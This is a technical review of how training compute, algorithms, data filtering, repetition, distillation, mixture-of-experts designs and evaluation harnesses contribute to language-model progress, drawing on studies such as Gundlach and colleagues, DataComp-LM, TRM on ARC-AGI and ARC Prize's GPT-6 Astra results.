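The highest estimates measure a different quantity, the rate at which the compute needed to match a capability falls after one developer has reached it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates this rate using scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests, and Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. For each of several score levels, it fits a line through the models that reached the level with less training compute than any earlier model that had reached it.

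On the median line, the compute needed to reach a given level fell 16-fold a year. A weighted average was 57-fold, and individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. The steepest line began with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with roughly a tenth of the compute. xAI had used more compute than the result required, so the drop doesn't mean that algorithms improved tenfold in a week.

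A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B accounted for the result. When the author reran the analysis without them, the average fell only to 44-fold a year and the median stayed at 16-fold. It is harder to answer the objections that developers increasingly train models to do well on popular tests, and that reasoning models do part of their computing after training, which this method doesn't count. The author's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

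One reason followers need less compute is distillation, in which a small model is trained on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of its teacher, Google's BERT, and took only 3 per cent as much compute to train, not counting the compute used to train BERT. Distillation can therefore make catching up look as if it takes very little compute, but it doesn't directly help the developer of the best model, who has no better model to learn from. Followers also know that a result is possible, and often roughly how the leader achieved it.

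Progress at the frontier is how fast the best models would improve if their developers never increased training compute. It is harder to measure because developers did increase it, so researchers have to estimate how well an old method would have performed with an amount of compute that nobody tried. Ho and colleagues needed k to make that estimate.

### Compute's share of the growth

If training compute grows fivefold a year, as it has for the largest language models, and algorithms improve a-fold, effective compute grows 5 × a-fold. The two factors multiply, so the way to split the growth between them is to compare their logarithms:

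compute's share = ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln a)

| Estimate | Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in effective compute | Physical compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 15× | 59% |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 30× | 47% |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 50× | 41% |
| MIRI, catching up | 60× | 300× | 28% |

The split is similar on the capability scale. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, and Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms alone would have added about 0.3, a little over half of the total gain.

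The last row doesn't describe the frontier, because it combines the rate at which followers cut their compute with the rate at which leaders increase theirs, and no developer does both with the same model. But uncertainty about the frontier is almost as wide. Compute's share falls from 100 per cent to 29 per cent across the full range Ho and colleagues found for the three families, from 1× to 50×.

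The split between compute and algorithms also changes over time. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, so compute grew at most 1.55× a year. If algorithms improved sixfold a year during that time, compute accounted for no more than 20 per cent of progress.

### Gains that grow with scale

All these shares assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing improvements from a small, modern Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They changed back, one at a time:

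- the activation function, which determines how strongly each unit in the network responds to its input;
- the way the model represents each token's position in the text;
- normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a manageable range;
- the schedule for lowering the learning rate;
- the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into parameter changes.

Each of these reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Gundlach and colleagues also compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced, which reads text one token at a time. Moving from the LSTM to the Transformer with all its improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain. The separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap.

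They then included published estimates for changes they hadn't tested: 2× for splitting a model into experts, 3× for better data and 1.6× for better ways of cutting text into tokens. This brought the total improvement to 76-fold. The formula in *Algorithmic progress in language models* implies an improvement of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, which is 290 times as large.

To find the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained each design at a range of sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 29 million. The reducible error fell in proportion to

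- compute^−0.093 for the modern Transformer;
- compute^−0.089 for a Transformer without most of the later improvements;
- compute^−0.067 for the LSTM.

The first two exponents are so close that the later improvements must save roughly the same proportion at every scale. The LSTM's is clearly smaller, so it falls further behind as compute increases. Setting the errors of the LSTM and the modern Transformer equal shows that the Transformer's advantage grows as

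compute^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ compute^0.39

which means that it increases about 2.4 times with every tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
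|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352× |
| From Kaplan's balance of model size and text to Hoffmann's | 3.7× |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The first two changes account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. Their total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, but it is much closer to that figure than 76 is.

The weak point is the extrapolation over about five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents were 25 per cent larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from about 490 to 36,000. An earlier version of the paper, which went up to 10²³ FLOP, gave more than 20,000. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs. The 3.7 comes from Hoffmann's original constants,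 which fitted the data badly.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the result as conclusive. Epoch AI is more cautious and doesn't want to rely too heavily on one study with such small models. Epoch AI's caution seems right about the size of the effect, but the direction is more certain because the gap widened within the range that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

### Why the shares aren't separate

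If the gains from better algorithms depend on scale, there is no single correct way to divide progress between algorithms and compute, because the split depends on which change is counted first. Suppose a developer starts with an LSTM and a tiny compute budget and ends with a Transformer and a compute budget typical of 2023. If we count the switch to the Transformer first, it yields about an eightfold gain, and the rest of the progress is attributed to compute. If we count the increase in compute first, the same switch yields about a 350-fold gain.

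The measured speed of progress also depends on which algorithm is the baseline. If developers kept training the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer and only increased the compute, their algorithms would appear to improve by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM. Their advantage over a dense Transformer would stay at twofold, so measured progress against that baseline would be zero.

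Developers with little compute have gained much less from the same discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms may have raised efficiency only about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law would have become 32 times as efficient over the same period.

However, scale can't explain all the progress. gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3 used about the same compute, so the newer model's higher score must come from better methods or better data. Both are Transformers, so the switch from LSTMs to Transformers doesn't explain the difference.

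### Tenfold since 2018?

Byrnes (2026) relies heavily on Gundlach's results in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He concludes that, apart from the Transformer and the correction to Kaplan's scaling advice, improvements to the core learning algorithm have made training less than ten times more efficient since 2018, a gain of about 30 per cent a year. He allows up to 3× for mixture-of-experts, 1.5× for the smaller changes Gundlach tested and 2× for others Gundlach didn't test.

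He puts four other kinds of progress in separate categories. Methods for handling long texts are important, but he doesn't know how to measure their effect. Better data has clearly helped. Some changes, such as reinforcement learning and the ability to use tools, let models do new things rather than do the old ones with less compute. Finally, engineering that makes better use of the hardware can save a lot at first, but the savings are limited because utilisation can't exceed 100 per cent.

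Byrnes thinks people often count this engineering twice. Suppose a company's utilisation falls from 60 to 40 per cent when it buys more chips, and its engineers then bring it back to 60. The company might report a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but anyone who has counted the new chips in full has already included that gain. Byrnes suspects this helps explain why Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that progress was running at about 4× a year. Byrnes stresses that he has never trained a language model, while Amodei knows the subject as well as almost anyone.

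As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small open-source model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests how the 600-fold saving might break down:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (engineering) × 8 (better data) = 600

He chose the factors to fit the total, so this shows only that his account is possible.

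One commenter objected that Gundlach and colleagues tested only six innovations, while the field has produced more than 40. The comment, which Anthropic's Claude mostly wrote, lists many methods from the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, including a more compact way to store earlier text, training the model to predict several tokens at once, and Muon, a newer optimiser that the commenter credits with a twofold gain. The commenter also cites a tenfold difference in compute between model families with the same HellaSwag score.

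One of the paper's authors replied that the study was meant to explain progress only up to mid-2023, and that most of these methods came later. That answers the criticism of the paper but not of Byrnes, who applies its results to the years up to 2026. Forty independent improvements of 10 per cent each would multiply to a 45-fold gain, but Gundlach's experiments suggest that the improvements wouldn't be independent, and a list of methods doesn't show how much each one saves. Byrnes responded by raising his estimate from between three- and fivefold to tenfold.

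Byrnes's estimate of 30 per cent a year and the sixfold estimate of Ho and colleagues differ partly because they count different things. Ho and colleagues measure test scores, so their figure includes better data and some of the benefit of reinforcement learning, which Byrnes counts separately. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data, though he sees signs that new training methods and network designs have begun to contribute more. If "algorithms" means only Byrnes's core category, the formula gives physical compute a share of 86 per cent, but only because it then leaves out data and post-training.

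### Are better algorithms bought with compute?

Researchers need computing capacity to find out which ideas work. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute in 2024 as on final training runs. The difference in FLOP is probably smaller. Final runs made up about 10 per cent of the cost, but they would make up about 18 per cent of the FLOP if experiments used chips half as efficiently as final runs do.

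Research compute can therefore grow unnoticed while training compute stays fixed. When a new model matches an old one with a sixth of the training compute, the calculation counts the whole saving as algorithmic progress, even if the developer used far more compute to discover the better algorithms than it saved.

Followers should be able to skip some of this work and spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern in MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax's share was more than twice OpenAI's, which fits the pattern. Anthropic says that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai's share was only slightly higher than OpenAI's, and MiniMax's share is about the same as Z.ai's if MiniMax's Hailuo models are excluded. Three companies are too few to show whether followers generally spend a larger share on final runs.

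A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most algorithmic innovations wouldn't have happened if the price of computing had stayed the same. The commenter says the ideas came from trial and error that researchers could afford only because compute was cheap, even though published papers make them look like the product of neat, clever reasoning.

Small experiments can also mislead. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pretraining, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and disappoint at large scale. An idea can also fail at small scale and work at large scale. Reasoning training, for example, would probably not have helped a model as weak as GPT-2. Kaplan's mistake did little harm at the sizes he tested, and correcting it took hundreds of training runs.

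Some discoveries take little compute, though. Gundlach's final experiments took three days on eight V100s, and many of the innovations they tested first appeared in papers that used only slightly larger models. Compute may matter more for confirming that such ideas work at scale than for finding them.

The question has become important because of a possible feedback loop called a software intelligence explosion. If AI systems could do AI research, they might improve their own algorithms, do better research as a result, and so on, without any new chips. Economists describe the strength of this loop with a number r. Each time the total research done so far doubles, algorithmic efficiency doubles r times. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each improvement is proportionally larger than the increase in research that produced it, and slows if r is below 1. Published estimates of r fall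 on both sides of 1.

Epoch AI finds two errors in those estimates, which bias r in opposite directions. Many of the estimates are based on algorithms improving only 3× a year. A higher rate would mean that past research achieved more, which raises r. But if much of the measured progress came from using the Transformer at larger scales, the estimates attribute gains to research that came from compute, and r should be lower. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme version of the second case, in which improvements in algorithms have no effect beyond what the available training compute can support. Automated researchers could then find much better algorithms but need more chips before those algorithms had any effect.

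This limit might not hold. Researchers could find methods that help equally at every scale, or methods that use a large training budget much better than the Transformer does. Ho doubts that either kind is easy to find, since people would probably have found them already, but he concedes that a vast number of automated researchers might find them. Better data may also get around the limit. Ho notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which he thinks better data explains more easily than scale does.

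Ho now considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before, but he still gives a roughly 15 per cent chance that automating AI research would lead to five orders of magnitude of software progress within a year. To reduce the uncertainty, he suggests repeating Gundlach's experiments with much larger models and studying what happens to progress when researchers run short of compute.

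## At equal compute, how much do data and architecture change the result?

Two developers with the same training compute can produce very different models. In one controlled test, changing only the filter used to select training text raised a model's score on exam questions from 35 to 44 per cent. Better text or a better network design typically reduces the compute needed for the same result by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Larger savings appear mostly on narrow tests or in comparisons that change several things at once. The software around a finished model can matter just as much. It raised one model's score on a set of puzzle games from 63 to almost 100 per cent without any new training.

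### Choosing the text

Much of the text that language models learn from comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. A lot of it is spam, menus and repetition, so developers filter it. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, built a test for comparing filters. Each participant selects a subset of the same pool of web text, then trains a model of a set size with the same code for the same number of tokens.

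For models with 7 billion parameters, trained on about 280 billion tokens, MMLU scores ranged from 35 to 44 per cent depending on the details of the data filter. Each MMLU question has four options, so guessing gives 25 per cent. The best filter's margin over guessing was therefore almost twice the worst filter's, with no extra training compute.

That filter was a simple classifier that looks at single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It did well because Li and colleagues carefully chose its examples of good and bad text. People's judgements of quality were of limited use in finding text that helps a model. Even the choice of program for extracting text from web pages changed the average score on 22 tasks by at least 2.5 points.

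Developers can find a good data filter without much computing capacity by comparing filters on small models. Ten filtering methods ranked nearly the same on models with 1.4 billion parameters as on models with 7 billion (a correlation of 0.96), and a run at the smaller size took about a fifteenth of the chip time.

Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens of their best text. It scored 64 per cent on MMLU, close to the 66 per cent of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much compute. However, better text explains only part of that ratio. Meta wanted a model that was cheap to run, so it trained a small one on far more text than is best for that size, and the last trillions of tokens added little. The refitted version of Hoffmann's formula predicts that the extra compute would lower reducible error by only about 15 per cent if the text were equally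 good.

Later methods choose training text for particular tasks. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) selects text by which neurons the text activates in a small model. Averaged over six tests, this reduced compute by a factor of 1.27 to 2.42, depending on the method it was compared with. On HellaSwag, the factor was 1.54 to 2.65. A developer building a general-purpose model may gain less from targeting particular tasks.

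### Gopher's tenfold advantage

The commenter who disputed Byrnes's low estimate of algorithmic progress offered a much larger figure for HellaSwag. DeepMind's Gopher family, from 2021, used about a tenth as much compute as two families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, to reach the same scores. None of the three families used distillation, and Gopher even followed Kaplan's mistaken advice on model size. The commenter found no published technique that would obviously explain the gap.

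Byrnes suspects that the data explains the result. DeepMind had 2.1 terabytes of text from books, about 20 times as much as the public collection that the other two families used, and books made up 27 per cent of Gopher's training text. DeepMind also had 2.7 terabytes of news. Byrnes accepts that unpublished techniques or better-tuned settings could be the explanation instead. The commenter thinks the two later teams made no simple mistakes but were behind where DeepMind was in 2021.

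The dates somewhat support Byrnes, because the 2023 models should have done better if published techniques were the main cause. But nobody has trained Gopher's design on the public text, or Pythia's design on DeepMind's text, so the comparison can't separate the effect of data from that of technique.

A tenfold saving in compute may also be a smaller improvement than it sounds. If ten times the compute adds five points to a test score, then any change in the training text that adds five points counts as a tenfold saving. On a test where scores rise slowly with compute, a modest improvement from any source is therefore equivalent to a very large increase in compute.

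### When a filter removes too much

Filtering improves the average quality of the text but leaves less of it. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked which text gives the best model when compute is unlimited. They took 670 million tokens at random from Common Crawl and applied five filters, which kept between 2 and 50 per cent of the text. They trained models of various sizes on each set, repeating the text many times.

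Unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute, but with enough compute, models of 330 million parameters or more did better when trained on it than on any of the filtered sets. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, and a large model soon learns all it can from them.

Large models also coped with deliberately spoiled text. Mohri and colleagues added web pages with the words in random order, though these pages still showed which words tend to occur together. The added pages made a model with 15 million parameters worse but eventually made one with 330 million better, except in the most extreme mixture, where training stopped before the larger model could catch up.

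Mohri and colleagues estimate that with about 10³⁰ FLOP or more, training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl pool could beat training on a standard filtered version. That is roughly 2,000 times GPT-6 Astra's training compute, if the estimate of 4 to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is right. If training compute grows fivefold a year, developers would reach 10³⁰ FLOP in just under five years. The prediction is a long extrapolation, because the largest pool in the experiments had 10 billion tokens.

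At ordinary budgets, it isn't clear that training-data filters should become looser as compute grows. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) tested how much text to keep at several model sizes and training lengths, and found no clear trend.

### Reading the same text again

A developer who runs out of new text can train on the old text again. Each pass is called an epoch. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that, in a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, repeated text was almost as good as new text for up to about four epochs. The gains from repetition continued to around 16 epochs and had ended by 40.

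Too much repetition causes overfitting, in which the model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. The 2023 formula doesn't allow for this, and Muennighoff and colleagues left out most of the runs in which it happened. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied it directly in *Pre-training under infinite compute* by limiting their models to 200 million tokens. With ordinary settings, extra compute could make the result worse. Too many epochs raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

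Part of the remedy was weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorising. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With that change, the loss fell steadily as the models grew:

loss ≈ 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. A model with 1.4 billion parameters is already within 0.04 of the floor at 3.43, which no single model trained this way could get below, however large it was.

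Kim and colleagues got below it by training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Three models with 300 million parameters each were enough. They estimate that the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the average of an unlimited number of models of unlimited size. They expect a similar advantage with more text, but Beam's main training phase used over 100,000 times as many tokens as their experiment.

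Smaller changes also help. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used random masking, a technique from language models that learn by filling in hidden tokens. They estimate that it helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text.

### When the text runs out

Kim and colleagues use estimates that web text grows by 3 per cent and pretraining compute grows fourfold each year. In May 2026, Mohri and colleagues still relied on a 2024 estimate that the internet holds 200 to 500 trillion tokens.

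With D tokens of text and 20 tokens per parameter, the best model has D/20 parameters, so the compute that makes full use of the text is

6 × (D / 20) × D = 0.3 × D²

If four epochs are as good as new text, D can be four times as large and the compute 16 times as large.

| Text available | One epoch | Four epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 trillion tokens (the best filtered set in *DataComp-LM*) | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
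| 200 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| 500 trillion tokens | 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |

A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 40 trillion tokens on this basis. A developer with only the filtered set would already have too little text. A developer who could use the whole internet would have enough for two to five more years at fivefold growth, but filters now remove much of that text.

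Models designed to be cheap to run are trained on more text per parameter, so they run short of text sooner. At Beam's ratio of about a thousand tokens per active parameter, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 290 trillion tokens, which could be more than the whole internet contains.

A developer who runs out of text can still use extra compute to train a larger model, but the gain is limited. By the refitted formula, when model size and text are best balanced, about half of the reducible error comes from the model's limited size and half from the limited text. If the text stops growing, even infinite compute can remove only the half that comes from size. With new text, about 50 times the compute would also halve the reducible error, and further increases would keep lowering it.

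This limit applies to pretraining on existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts at tasks, so a developer needs suitable tasks and a way to score the attempts more than additional existing text.

### Turning compute into text

Distillation, or training one model on another's output, can make up for a shortage of text. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter student on the output of eight models of the same size. The student kept 83 per cent of the benefit of using all eight, and its loss was below the 3.43 that one infinitely large model would reach without distillation. Even a single teacher of the student's own size helped. The process added no outside information, so the gains came from using more compute on the same 200 million tokens.

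Developers can also have a model write new training material, known as synthetic data, or reword existing text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* mentions a 2023 model trained on artificial textbooks and a 2024 study that used reworded web pages instead of repeating data. For Kimi K2, Moonshot reworded texts on mathematics and general knowledge, and this reportedly worked better than repeating the originals.

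Generating training data with a teacher model can take more compute than training the student model on it. A teacher with 100 billion active parameters uses 2 × 10²³ FLOP to generate a trillion tokens. Training a student with 10 billion parameters on those tokens takes 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a third as much. The gap in chip time is probably wider, because generating text uses chips less fully than training does. The usual figure for training compute includes only the student's training.

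Training also misses much of the information in the data. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) let models retrieve text from their own training data while answering questions. This improved MMLU scores as much as a 4.86-fold increase in training compute would have, on average over five scales, but the equivalent increase was only 2.88-fold at the largest scale. Larger training runs therefore seem to miss less of the information.

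### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of a Transformer's large blocks of parameters with many smaller ones, called experts. A small part of the network, the router, scores each expert for each token. Only the experts with the highest scores process the token, and the model adds up their outputs, weighted by score. In DeepSeek's V3, the router picks eight of 256 experts for each token, and one more expert processes every token.

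This lets a model store far more than it computes with at any moment. Byrnes and Gundlach et al. use figures of a two- to threefold saving in training compute.

Sparsity saves a smaller share of chip time than of operations. Beam's training ran at 21 per cent of the chips' peak speed, while the dense Llama 3.1 405B reached 41 per cent. If sparsity caused the whole difference, a design that halved the operations would save almost no time, and one that cut them to a third would save about a third of the time. Beam's low figure surely has other causes, so sparsity probably slows the chips by less than this. The inactive parameters also take up memory. At one byte each, Beam's 501 billion parameters would need seven H100s, although its active ones would fit in one.

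### A model with 7 million parameters

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) takes the opposite approach and uses a small set of parameters over and over. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) introduced it in *Less is More* and tested it on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

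TRM starts with a rough answer and a set of internal notes. Its network, which has only two layers, revises the notes six times and then the answer once. It does this three times in each improvement step, for up to 16 steps.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | undisclosed | 37.0% | 4.9% |
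| Grok 4, with reasoning | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| Grok 4, in a custom-built system | 1.7 trillion | 79.6% | 29.4% |

Training TRM on four H100s took about three days and at most 10²¹ FLOP, a 20,000th of the compute used to train GPT-4. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the work won first place among the papers in the 2025 competition. But Grok 4 scored much higher, so TRM didn't show that large models had reached their limit on these puzzles.

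TRM's score depends heavily on training with the puzzles used in the test. It trains on their worked examples, though not on the grids it will have to solve, and learns a separate identifier for each puzzle. When Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, replaced the correct identifiers with blank or random ones, accuracy fell from 40 per cent to zero. TRM therefore can't attempt a new puzzle just by looking at the examples, as a person would, because it has to be trained on them first.

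TRM's count of 7 million parameters leaves out its identifiers. For ARC-AGI-1, the model trains on about 960 tasks in a thousand versions each, and each version has its own identifier of 512 learned numbers, which makes roughly 490 million in total.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, had already analysed TRM's predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM still scored 31 per cent, down from 41, when it trained only on the evaluation puzzles, so most of its ability came from the puzzles it would be tested on. An ordinary Transformer of the same size scored within about five points of HRM. Repeated revision mattered more. Going from one pass to eight doubled the score, mainly because training with revision improved even the model's first answer.

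Roye-Azar and colleagues found that TRM's accuracy was already 38.25 per cent after the first round of revision and rose to only 40.5 per cent by the end. TRM gained more from voting, which means solving a thousand rotated, shifted or recoloured versions of each puzzle and giving the most common answer. With a single version, it scored 29.25 per cent.

TRM takes little compute to train and little memory to store, but with all this repetition, it doesn't clearly use less compute per answer. Each version can require 336 passes through the network, so a full-sized grid with a thousand versions takes about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, enough for DeepSeek R1 to write nearly 60,000 tokens.

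It is also narrow and needs separate training for each kind of puzzle. The version that solved 87 per cent of very hard Sudokus solved none of the mazes. Doubling the number of layers, with less repetition to keep the compute about equal, lowered the Sudoku score to 79.5 per cent. Jolicoeur-Martineau also found that adding experts made results much worse. With only a thousand original puzzles to learn from, a bigger network overfits, as Kim and colleagues' language models did.

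Better designs still help at this size. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) replaces TRM's notes and answer with a single set of numbers, some of which change quickly and some slowly. With the same number of parameters and compute as TRM, the new model's best Sudoku score was 92.1 per cent, against 88.3 for TRM. The new model reached 50 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

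On the mazes, the new design brought no improvement, but better data did. TRM was trained on rotated and reflected mazes. When one of these mazes had two equally short paths, its answer followed a different rule from the test answers. After Glass and colleagues corrected the training answers, TRM scored 94.5 per cent, up from the published 85.3. They also changed some training settings, so the correction may not account for the whole gain.

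### One model, two scores

A trained model's performance can also depend on its harness, the software that shows it a task, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the same model under two harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal.

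The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model. Between turns, the model keeps only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer designed for its model. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
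|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent come from different effort settings, but the gap is almost as large at maximum effort. The higher-scoring harness seems to have used less compute, though ARC Prize reports costs and tokens rather than FLOP. It cost a third less at maximum effort, and it used 49 per cent fewer tokens across the games that both harnesses solved at the same effort setting.

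An earlier experiment by OpenAI, Astra's developer, helps explain why. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous model, had to keep working out each game again because the harness discarded its reasoning after every move. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the history grew too long. When the harness kept Sol's reasoning and condensed the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but ARC Prize found the same effect with Astra.

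Only part of the improvement came from the harness. Under the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the games that ARC Prize keeps off the internet, and Astra scored 62.7. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people, including TNW, instead compared Sol's 7.8 with the 99.9 Astra scored with a different harness, which mixes the improvement in the model with the change of harness.

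### Sutton and Hooker

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that can use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. If he is right, researchers' clever choices should matter less as compute grows. The filtering experiments fit this well, as the title of Mohri and colleagues' paper reflects. Human-designed filters gave better results when compute was scarce but worse results when it was plentiful.

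Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, is more sceptical about compute. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), she argued that an idea can succeed because it suits the chips and software of its time, not because it is better than the alternatives. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she asked whether bigger is always better, because some proposed rules treat models as riskier once their training compute passes a set level. Her later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* argues that the link between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast, and that small models now routinely beat much larger ones.

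Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, repeats two of her examples: Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B. These comparisons show that the number of parameters is a poor guide to ability, but they are weaker evidence about compute. Llama 3 8B, for instance, has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters but took over twice as much compute to train. The larger model in each pair is also older. Among the Llama 3.1 models, which Meta released together, the largest is clearly the best.

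The strongest support for Hooker comes from experiments that held compute fixed and changed either the data, as Li did with filters, or the method, as Glass and colleagues did with a new design. TRM is weaker support, because it beat some large models only on puzzles it had trained for. The experiments of Kim and colleagues partly support both sides. More compute made the models worse until the researchers changed the method, as Hooker would expect, but averaging many models is the kind of general method Sutton favours, one that uses a lot of compute.

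Sutton's claim is about which methods work best in the long run, but a developer has to choose a method for the chips available now. If unfiltered text starts to outperform filtered text only at 10³⁰ FLOP, filtering will remain worthwhile for years. The choice can also depend on how well a method suits the chips. Mixture-of-experts models need fewer operations than dense models, but today's chips carry out those operations less efficiently. An equally good idea that suited the chips even less might never get a large training run.

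## Do the developers with the most capacity have the best models?

The developers with the most computing capacity make nearly all the leading models, but their ranking by capacity is a poor predictor of which has the best model. At the end of 2025, Meta's AI lab had almost as much capacity as Anthropic but a far weaker model. Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's capacity, yet within a year its best model scored higher than OpenAI's on a widely used index.

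A study of 809 models attributes 80 to 90 per cent of the best models' performance to training compute. The models' compute differed by a factor of thousands, while the compute of the largest American developers differs by a factor of about three.

### From a company's chips to one model

Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than any other company, but its lab, Google DeepMind, used only about a third of that. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) deducts chips that Google had bought but not yet switched on, which leaves 3.4 million. About half of Google's AI capacity serves its cloud business, and some of the rest runs other products, so Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used 46 per cent of this, or 1.6 million H100e (90 per cent interval: 1 million to 2.5 million). Meta had about 1.7 million H100e in operation and used roughly half of that capacity to recommend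 posts and adverts. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost no chips and rent nearly everything they use.

A lab also has to divide its capacity between research and serving users. OpenAI split its capacity about evenly in 2025, leaving the equivalent of some 900,000 H100 chips for research. In 2024, about a tenth of its spending on research compute went on final training runs. At that rate, final training runs would have used about 5 per cent of its total capacity in 2025. A company can therefore have twice its rival's capacity and still put less compute into its best model.

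### The "secret sauce" study

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked at the compute behind individual models. Their 809 models date from October 2022 to March 2025, and most come from a public leaderboard of open models. They left out reasoning models because they had no data on how much computation those models do while answering. For each model they calculated training compute from its parameters and tokens, and took its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, corrected for guessing. They then fitted

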